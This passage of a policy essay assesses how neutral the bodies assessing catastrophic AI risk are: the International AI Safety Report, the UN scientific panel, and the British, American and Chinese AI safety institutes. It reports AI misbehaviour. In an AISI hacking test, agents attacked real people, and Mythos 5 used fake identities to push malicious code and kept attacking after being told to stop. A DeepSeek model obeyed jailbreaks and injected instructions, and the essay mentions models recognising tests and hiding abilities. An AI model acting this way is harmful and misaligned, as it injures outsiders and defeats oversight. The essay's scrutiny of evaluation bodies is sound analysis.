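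The lack of an American nominee probably did very little harm to the text. The report never needed American consent, its writers include people at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT, and the large American AI companies reviewed the draft as usual. But the report now has a Chinese nominee and no American one, so an official in Washington can call it a foreign document about American companies. That would be unfair to the writers, but the missing nominee is still a serious weakness in a body that both countries would need to trust, and better science would not fix it.

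### Who writes it and what they can see

The most obvious criticism concerns the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), he said that AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways" and that their developers offered "no convincing technical solutions". He urged governments to act now. Someone who disagrees with him could ask how he can also have the final say on a neutral summary of the evidence. The report's 2026 edition also lists research into separating an AI's ability to predict from its ability to act as one possible remedy for loss of control. Bengio's own non-profit, LawZero, works on that idea.

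Bengio's defenders can point to the people he appointed. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued that AI is a "normal" technology whose effects will spread slowly. The edition gives their side of the argument about loss of control as much room as Bengio's, and mentions the research on prediction only as one direction among several. The ICRC also took a public position on landmines without losing its reputation for neutrality. But the ICRC had already worked in war zones for decades, whereas the Safety Report's reputation depends heavily on one well-known man. It might be wise to give the final decision on wording to two co-chairs who are known to disagree.

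Nearly all the writers who list an institution work in Europe or North America. The only clear exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Roughly a quarter work at organisations that focus on the risks or governance of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. These specialists know the literature on catastrophic risk best, so leaving them out would be strange. The senior advisers come from a somewhat wider range of countries and include two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but advisers only comment on what others have written.

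Under the 2024 rules, reports should be open about contributors' interests. The contributor list in the 2026 edition includes employers but not shareholdings, grants or paid consultancies. The EU's scientific panel requires its members to declare their interests publicly, and the Safety Report could easily adopt the same rule.

The Safety Report summarises existing research, so whoever writes it can use only what others have decided to publish. Much of its evidence on models recognising tests comes from the companies that built those models, and the edition notes that developers have incentives to keep important information secret. The rules allow sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because waiting for journals would leave out the newest models. The edition also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute on how well models perform the steps needed to copy themselves, so the institute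 supplies both some of the evidence and most of the staff who handle criticism of the draft. The test results are public, so others can check them, but a secretariat with no research of its own to defend would avoid the problem.

### A mandate from a summit

The Safety Report has almost no legal standing. No treaty mentions it, and no UN resolution created it. Its mandate comes from a statement by the chair of a two-day meeting, which recorded that the countries present had agreed to support the work. The summits that followed have no firmer basis. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* finds that they still rely on informal arrangements, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by the host country, although countries have volunteered to host the summits up to 2028.

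The Safety Report is also a publication with no legal personality. It cannot sign an agreement with a company to see secret test results, and it has no archive that a court would have to respect. A judge could cite it as expert evidence, like any good review of research. But no government has accepted the Safety Report's findings the way the governments in the climate case had accepted the IPCC's.

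The report's informal mandate let work start within weeks and spared the writers years of negotiation over procedure. It also means that if Britain withdrew its staff, no other country would have a duty to replace them. The UN General Assembly could have given the report a firmer mandate by adopting it, but in August 2025 it created its own panel instead.

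## What can the UN scientific panel on AI say and do?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, has a much firmer mandate than the Safety Report. No UN member state objected when the General Assembly created it in August 2025. But governments also limited the mandate, and some of those limits matter a great deal for catastrophic risk.

### What the resolution allows

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General advertises the posts and recommends a list of candidates for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve.

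Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also leaves open who reviews them and what happens if one reveals a problem.

The Panel's main task is to write a yearly report that synthesises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may also issue shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The co-chairs may brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and others that was created by the same resolution and has no power to regulate.

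No government approves the Panel's findings, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says they are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Panel therefore avoids the line-by-line negotiation that slows the IPCC, and it published its first report less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The drawback, as with the Safety Report, is that no government has agreed to any of the findings.

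The Panel must be "non-prescriptive", so it cannot call for a ban. When it launched its first report on 1 July 2026, a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. His co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, said that the lack of recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

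This may be a sensible bargain, but it lets the Panel do only half of what the ICRC did in the landmine campaign, and that half is publishing evidence. The Panel could probably also make conditional statements, as the IPCC does when it states how far emissions must fall to keep warming below a given level. For example, it could list the tests a company would have to pass before anyone could be confident of shutting its system down. A government or a campaign group would then have to propose making the tests compulsory.

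### Military AI and the gap between two resolutions

The founding resolution limits the Panel to the "non-military domain". Eight months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which covers military AI from design to decommissioning and excludes AI "in the civilian domain". Autonomous weapons are the subject of separate talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

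On paper, the first two resolutions together cover everything, but many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. A company may sell the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to a defence ministry. Suppose a military laboratory adapts that model for cyber operations, and the resulting agent escapes and spreads through civilian networks. The Panel could study the damage to the hospitals, but it would have a much weaker case for asking how the laboratory had trained the agent or why the safeguards had failed, and those are the questions that would help to prevent another escape.

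Biological weapons raise the same difficulty. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reads its mandate as excluding malicious uses of chemistry and biology "to the extent that they concern military domain". It can therefore assess whether a model would help a cult make a virus, but not whether the same model would help a government's weapons programme, even though the scientific question is nearly identical.

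The Panel's 40 scientists assess only civilian AI. For military AI, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General only to collect and summarise the views of governments and others, so no UN body of scientists assesses the evidence. Governments with large armies probably wanted this, and they might have blocked the Panel's resolution if it had covered military AI.

The ICRC could fill part of this gap. The military resolution lists it among the bodies that help states understand the subject, and calls for the Secretary-General to invite its views. If an AI agent escaped from an army's laboratory, the ICRC could speak about the military side and the Panel about the civilian side without new mandates, but neither could demand to see classified files.

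### The vote on the members

The Panel lost its unanimous support within six months. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 nominees. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

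The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), Lovelace also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

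The resolution doesn't support the complaint about authority, since the Panel can't regulate anyone. The complaint about selection has more merit. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 applications, and the Secretary-General picked 40 candidates. The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole, so a government could vote its objection to one person only by opposing the whole list or abstaining. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom its delegate accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

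China voted in favour. Its delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue", and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Many developing countries want the same thing. The Panel can work on capacity-building and still study catastrophic risk, but its 40 members are part-time, so any time they spend on capacity-building leaves less for loss of control.

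The Panel has two American and two Chinese members. Both Americans are academics, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado. Their presence helps the Panel's scientific work more than its political standing. The United States only declined to put its name to the Safety Report, but it voted against appointing the Panel. An American official who wanted to dismiss a warning from the Panel could point to that vote.

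### Catastrophic risk in the first report

Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the preliminary report in about a month and a half. It covers seven fields, from farming to child safety, and only a small part of it is about catastrophic risk. In that part, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

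The Panel found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Developers also lack dependable ways to detect a model that is hiding its abilities or only pretending to share their aims. The Panel adds that developers increasingly use AI to build AI, reportedly to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder.

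The Panel was less sure about biological misuse. It found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to make a dangerous biological agent, but it listed the size of this risk among the questions that science cannot yet answer. It had firmer evidence on hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

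A weakness of the Panel's report is that it leaves out expert disagreement about loss of control. On the economy, it gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. On loss of control, it gives no such range and does not mention the experts who think the danger is remote, although the Safety Report had described both camps a few months earlier. A reader who knew only the UN report might think that researchers broadly agree about this risk.

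The two reports also overlap, despite their separate mandates. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma", the problem that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late to act on. Since Bengio leads both, a government should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". The need for consensus among 40 people probably did make the text more cautious in places. But the report's disclaimer allows members to disagree with individual points, so some may have put their names to a report more alarming than they would have written themselves.

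There are also signs of haste. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the chapter it draws on uses 1940. A box on Mozilla's Firefox browser describes a "1,000% surge" in the discovery of security bugs, but a rise from 20 or 30 fixes a month to 423 is at least 1,300%. These errors are trivial, but critics could use them to discredit the panel, as they did with the IPCC's wrong date for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers.

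The Panel also went beyond describing evidence. It wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers and governments, which is awkward advice because the Panel is itself part of the UN.

### Reception in Geneva and later work

The Panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Secretary-General António Guterres had told governments at the launch not to wait. But the Dialogue does not adopt or reject the Panel's findings, and the only text it must produce is a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, so governments could welcome the report without committing themselves to any of it. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) shows that Uruguay's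 delegate had already praised the "impartial panel" at a June briefing, before the report was out.

Press coverage focused on the warning about catastrophe, though not quite in the Panel's words. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) attributed almost the same statement to the Panel. The report, which is worded slightly more carefully, says there is no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions and, separately, that catastrophe is possible. When the chairs of an assessment body speak more strongly than its report, the press will often attribute their words to the body.

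Other readers cared more about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, which the report also documents. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The Panel had written that a global AI fund "may help". Guterres, who recommended the Panel's members, had proposed the fund.

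The Panel published its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, in September. It plans others on subjects such as child safety, the environment and how well existing rules work. The first full annual report will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The briefs are therefore the Panel's best way to speak quickly, and it can choose their subjects without asking any government.

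### Company employees, donors and missing rules

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The panel's two Americans are both academics, so these four must hold other nationalities, and the limit of two members per nationality did not restrict American corporate influence. The count leaves out ties to Chinese companies, but Wang Jian, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

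Four of the Panel's 40 members cannot impose a conclusion, but they might be able to soften one, because the authors aim for broad consensus. The UN Panel could adopt a narrower rule than the EU panel's ban on working for AI providers, and keep company employees from drafting text about their employer or its competitors.

Outsiders can't tell whether the UN Panel already does this, because its founding resolution contains almost no rules of procedure. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. Member states decide the IPCC's procedures, but the UN Panel has to write its own. At the February vote, the British delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

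The disclosures made by July were not detailed enough for Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they point out that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. But readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust, and cannot tell whether catastrophic risk is prominent because of the evidence or because of who the members are.

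The co-chairs had explained part of the method at the June briefing. Seven working groups wrote the drafts, and any member could attend any group's meetings. A smaller team, with a volunteer from each group, handled urgent editing. This is more than the critics acknowledge, but it leaves unclear what members did when they disagreed. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish competing views with the reasons for each, set up a committee on conflicts of interest, and pool its donations so that no donor can be linked to a particular finding. These changes would be cheap, and most would not need a new resolution.

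In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and many AI researchers have one, because a few foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the work on AI safety. But Panel members already have to disclose their interests to the UN, and if the UN had published those disclosures in February, readers could have judged the ties for themselves before a newspaper reported them.

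It is also unclear how independent the Panel is from the UN. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government "or other source", and the three people who helped draft the text answered to the Panel on matters of content. But nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs, and the UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat. Oweke says governments had not wanted that office in charge, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. It is hard to tell how much this affected the text, but its favourable comments about a UN platform and a global fund will not reassure readers who suspect UN influence.

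### Co-chairs who support red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. The organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Bengio signed the call, and Ressa announced it in a speech at the UN. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

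The members elected both of them co-chairs six months later. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether two people who have already called for a treaty will weigh the evidence for one fairly. Ressa's statement in the press release that the risks "to our species" are too high has probably added to that doubt.

The ICRC's history partly answers this, since Blagden's study of landmines was useful even though the ICRC had already called for a ban. Many people who study a danger closely come to want something done about it, so excluding them would remove much of the expertise. Bengio and Ressa also signed openly, before they were appointed, and 38 other people share responsibility for the text.

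But the ICRC took its position as an institution, so it was clear which statements were its own. The UN Panel may not take a position at all, while its two best-known members regularly do. At the launch, Ressa was careful to say that she was making one remark "not as a panel chair", but few people who saw a clip of it would remember the distinction. The simplest remedy would be for the co-chairs to stop campaigning for particular rules while they hold the post, though the campaign would lose two of its best advocates. Alternatively, the members could elect a vice-chair who publicly doubts the need for red lines, since the resolution allows up to three vice-chairs.

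### Whether the definition of AI hides people

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, accuses the Panel of a different kind of bias. Salvaggio compares its definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, described systems that someone has designed and that pursue "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped both that phrase and the reference to design. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The UN Panel then defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", mentioning neither a designer nor objectives.

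Salvaggio argues that this wording affects policy. For example, the Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. He says that companies trained the models on human ratings that rewarded flattery, and that executives released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. A regulator who reads the Panel's version may look for a fault in the model instead of examining the company's decisions. Salvaggio adds that warnings about existential risk are free advertising for the industry because they make its products sound powerful.

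The Panel says more about companies than this suggests. It writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes a line attributing most of the harm to design and deployment decisions, though he thinks the rest of the report undermines it.

There is also a good reason not to build human objectives into the definition. Loss of control is partly the worry that a system will pursue aims nobody gave it, and a definition limited to human-defined objectives could exclude this case, which matters most. A warning can give a company free advertising and still be true, so pointing out the advertising does not help anyone decide whether the danger is real.

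Salvaggio is right about the grammar, though, and the Panel could easily correct it. "The company trained a model that deceived its testers" is as accurate as "the model deceived its testers", and a government reading it would know whom to ask about the deception. Neutral bodies are often tempted to leave out the people responsible. Leaving them out did little harm with landmines, because everybody knew who laid them, but the public knows much less about who decides how to train an AI model.

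### What the Panel can see

The resolution asks the Panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research". It gives the Panel no power to inspect a company, demand documents or test a model, and no government has to help it. The members may consult outside experts informally, so a company could volunteer information, but it could also choose what to share.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges in its report that companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and that even government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Confidence in safety therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel still relies heavily on evidence from developers, or from groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

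The criticism is fair for some findings and less so for others. Anthropic reported that its own model had found the old flaw in OpenBSD. But the Firefox figures came from Mozilla, which makes the browser and could count its own repairs. METR, an independent evaluator that often depends on companies for early access, produced the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. The Panel could help readers by stating, for each important finding, whether the evidence came from the developer, an outside tester or a user.

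The Panel's members have a legal protection that they have hardly needed so far. As UN "experts on mission", they are immune under a 1946 convention from legal proceedings over what they say or write in their work, and their papers are inviolable. In the 1990s companies in Malaysia sued another UN expert, Param Cumaraswamy, for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview about the country's courts. In 1999 the International Court of Justice held that he was immune and that Malaysia's courts should have dealt with the question of immunity at the outset.

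An AI company would therefore struggle to sue a Panel member over an unwelcome finding, or to get hold of the notes behind it. This resembles the ICRC's protection from having to testify, except that the Secretary-General can waive an expert's immunity when that immunity would obstruct justice. The ICRC also gets access to prisons, whereas the UN Panel has no right to see a company's secrets, even though it could keep them fairly safely.

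### The review in 2027

During the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, governments will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 technology agreement in which they first promised to create the Panel. The Panel's founding resolution allows the Assembly to decide at that review whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue. The Assembly could renew, rewrite or end them. If it did nothing, the Panel would presumably carry on, since the resolution sets no expiry date and the present members' terms run until February 2029.

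The Panel will present its first full report in May 2027, and a few months later the governments that heard it will decide whether the Panel should continue. Members who want it to continue may hesitate to publish something that offends a large group of states. The ICRC does not face this problem, because a vote in the UN General Assembly cannot end its role under the Geneva Conventions.

The United States probably can't abolish the Panel, since it has no veto in the Assembly and found only one ally in February. It could do more damage by discouraging donors. Under the resolution, the UN is to support the Panel from existing resources and voluntary contributions, and Bengio has already asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings.

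Developing countries may have more influence over the outcome. According to Oweke, their bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and governance and to have a larger part in nominating its members, while richer countries fiercely opposed any such role for governments. The bloc's 134 countries would have more than two-thirds of the Assembly's votes if they all voted together. They could use the review to reopen the question, and the Panel might then gain support from governments but lose some independence.

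The review could also make the Panel more useful on catastrophic risk if governments let it study civilian disasters that begin in military laboratories and asked it to accept confidential documents from companies. The Assembly cannot force a company to hand anything over, but it could ask each government to report every year whether its companies had refused a request from the Panel, and why.

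## Can government AI safety institutes be neutral?

The UN Panel has to rely on what companies publish or volunteer. A safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, can often examine a model directly, sometimes before its release. That gives it better access to evidence than any of the panels have. But each institute belongs to a single government, and the two governments that matter most are rivals.

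### What the testers can see

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described tests of three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. If testers find a problem in an unreleased model, the company can still fix it before the public uses it. AISI staff put the three models in simulated situations where they had a chance to misbehave. According to AISI, this is much harder than measuring what a model can do, because the tester has to find out what it would choose to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests of four advanced models using such methods.

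Companies also let the institute switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so its staff can measure what a model could do for someone who got past the filters. For some tests, staff can also read the model's full written reasoning, which most companies show the public only in summary.

### Who controls the institutes

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff ultimately answer to a minister. No law obliges a company to hand over an unreleased model, so a company that disliked a finding could refuse the next test. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary", and it has separate agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

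AISI still publishes unwelcome results about its partners. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But outsiders can't tell what AISI leaves out to protect companies' secrets. It also lacks the ICRC's right to keep information from the courts, so a British judge could order it to disclose a company's documents unless ministers showed that secrecy served the public interest.

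The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It depends on agreements with companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024. The White House has recently moved closer to running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House and report to them.

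China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models. The association has no known power to make companies hand over their models. Chinese regulators have more power, since rules from 2023 require companies to file a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. The association's members can publish research under their own names, but they would probably struggle to release a finding that embarrassed the Chinese government.

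### New names and new purposes

The British and American bodies both began in late 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI), saying it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The change made little difference to AISI's work on catastrophic risk. It has since published a test of whether models can copy themselves and a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee.

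The American change went further. According to NIST, Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. He complained at the time that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A month later President Trump's AI Action Plan told the centre to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models.

The centre changed its name again in 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term also appears in its technical work, including a draft guide to measuring "SI-Driven Uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

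None of this proves that anyone altered a test result. But in each country a minister could change the body's purpose without a vote in the legislature, whereas no government can rewrite the ICRC's statutes. A company deciding whether to share embarrassing information with an institute has to guess who will control the institute after the next election, and a foreign government has even more reason to worry.

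### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US centre, CAISI, published its first evaluation under the Action Plan on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation.

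The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Refusals that are this easy to get round offer little protection against catastrophic misuse.

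Lutnick called the evaluation a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". A Chinese official could dismiss the evaluation because of that framing alone.

The summary was also less precise than the tests. It said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the supporting figure was for only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Tom's Hardware then reported that American models in general cost about 35% less.

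The centre also said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's models, against 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). A neutral tester would also have checked how often each model repeated misleading claims from other governments, including the American one.

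The main published criticism, Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, is weaker than these points. Hartford objects that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or spying in DeepSeek's models, which is true, but the centre alleged neither in its summary. Hartford also accuses the centre of turning open science into a security scare, but acknowledges in a note that the conclusions about its motives are personal opinion. The essay gives good reason to distrust the centre's framing but does not show that any measurement was wrong.

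CAISI's later work makes deliberate distortion look less likely. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on two mathematics tests and one science test. It judged the Chinese model about eight months behind the leading American ones but cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its earlier message about cost. AISI found that the same model was about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, it showed the statistical uncertainty in its results and left space for the developer's own figures.

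The choice of models is harder to defend, because a body that publishes only one side's failures isn't neutral even if its tests are accurate. All the evaluations of named models that NIST lists since the June 2025 change are of Chinese models. The Action Plan also told the centre to collaborate with leading American developers, so American companies may learn about weaknesses in their models privately, while the centre announces those in Chinese models publicly.

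### An incident in the UK institute's own tests

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had run a hacking exercise with several models on a simulated network 122 times, and staff found that in ten of those runs an agent had also acted against real people or organisations on the internet (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

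AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst of these, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The institute ended the tests within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later. It acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' safeguards against hacking. It also had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, and the unauthorised actions had begun three days before the alert. Mistakes in some of the instructions had made the task look impossible unless the agents went outside the test's limits.

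Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* judged AISI's incident less concerning in some ways than the companies' own incidents, partly because AISI caught it faster. Anthropic responded more diplomatically at first, telling Axios that the incident showed the need for a wider conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

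In October AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of why the models had behaved as they did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the full version. The researchers replayed the worst case without an internet connection and changed what Mythos 5 knew. One version of its notes contained 16 changes indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. When the researchers asked the model directly, it usually said that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

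Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 invented scenarios. Six of them sometimes tried to attack someone outside the exercise. AISI had therefore investigated its own accident and found a problem in the products of two companies it depends on for access.

### What a self-investigation can miss

The October investigation covers only the models' part in the incident. AISI described its security changes separately. In August, it had admitted that it did not revisit its judgment about internet access "quickly enough" as models improved, but it did not explain who was responsible for doing so. An outside investigator would probably have started with that question. In Britain, a branch separate from the aviation regulator investigates air accidents, so that the regulator does not have to investigate its own decisions.

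AISI also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run the simulations and classify every response, including its own. Reading so many transcripts would take people a very long time, so using a model was reasonable. But OpenAI could fairly ask whether a competitor's product had judged its models by the same standard. Repeating the classification with an OpenAI model would be an easy way to check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's investigation. The two organisations shared findings while they worked but wrote separate accounts, which XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer Anthropic models behaved much better.

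Anthropic and AISI disagreed about the reason. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised that their behaviour was being tested, a problem the Safety Report had already noted.

Anthropic sells the newer models, so its explanation is convenient. AISI had an interest in drawing attention to the model rather than to its own open internet connection. The two agree about what Mythos 5 did, which is reassuring because Anthropic had a strong incentive to dispute it. But neither can settle their disagreement over how to explain it alone. AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic has that information, but outsiders would have to trust its account.

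AISI agreed to give the transcripts to the evaluator METR for an outside review. The value of such a review depends partly on its terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

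METR has better terms for investigating several incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic promised METR wide access to transcripts and said that employees could share confidential information with it. AISI could offer METR at least as much, give up any veto and publish the agreement, which should be fairly easy for a government that asks companies to accept outside scrutiny.

### The international network

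The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By February 2026 the network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, although Australia and Canada still have AI Safety Institutes.

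China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes and does not appear to have joined since. The network can help institutes compare methods, but it cannot claim to represent both sides of the main rivalry in AI.

The network's joint exercises have mostly been about how to test. One in 2025 asked models similar questions in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Another that year tested how agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for evaluations. This work is useful because countries cannot compare results if they test differently, but agreeing on a method is still far from jointly issuing a warning about a particular model.

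The British and American bodies jointly tested an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Britain's involvement makes a simple mistake less likely, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, which would see two allies assessing a competitor.

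### Could rivals test together?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 American scientists took their instruments to a Soviet test site and measured an explosion there, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. Neither team was neutral, but each government had readings from its own scientists and did not have to take the other's word. The treaty entered into force in 1990, after both governments had agreed on stricter verification.

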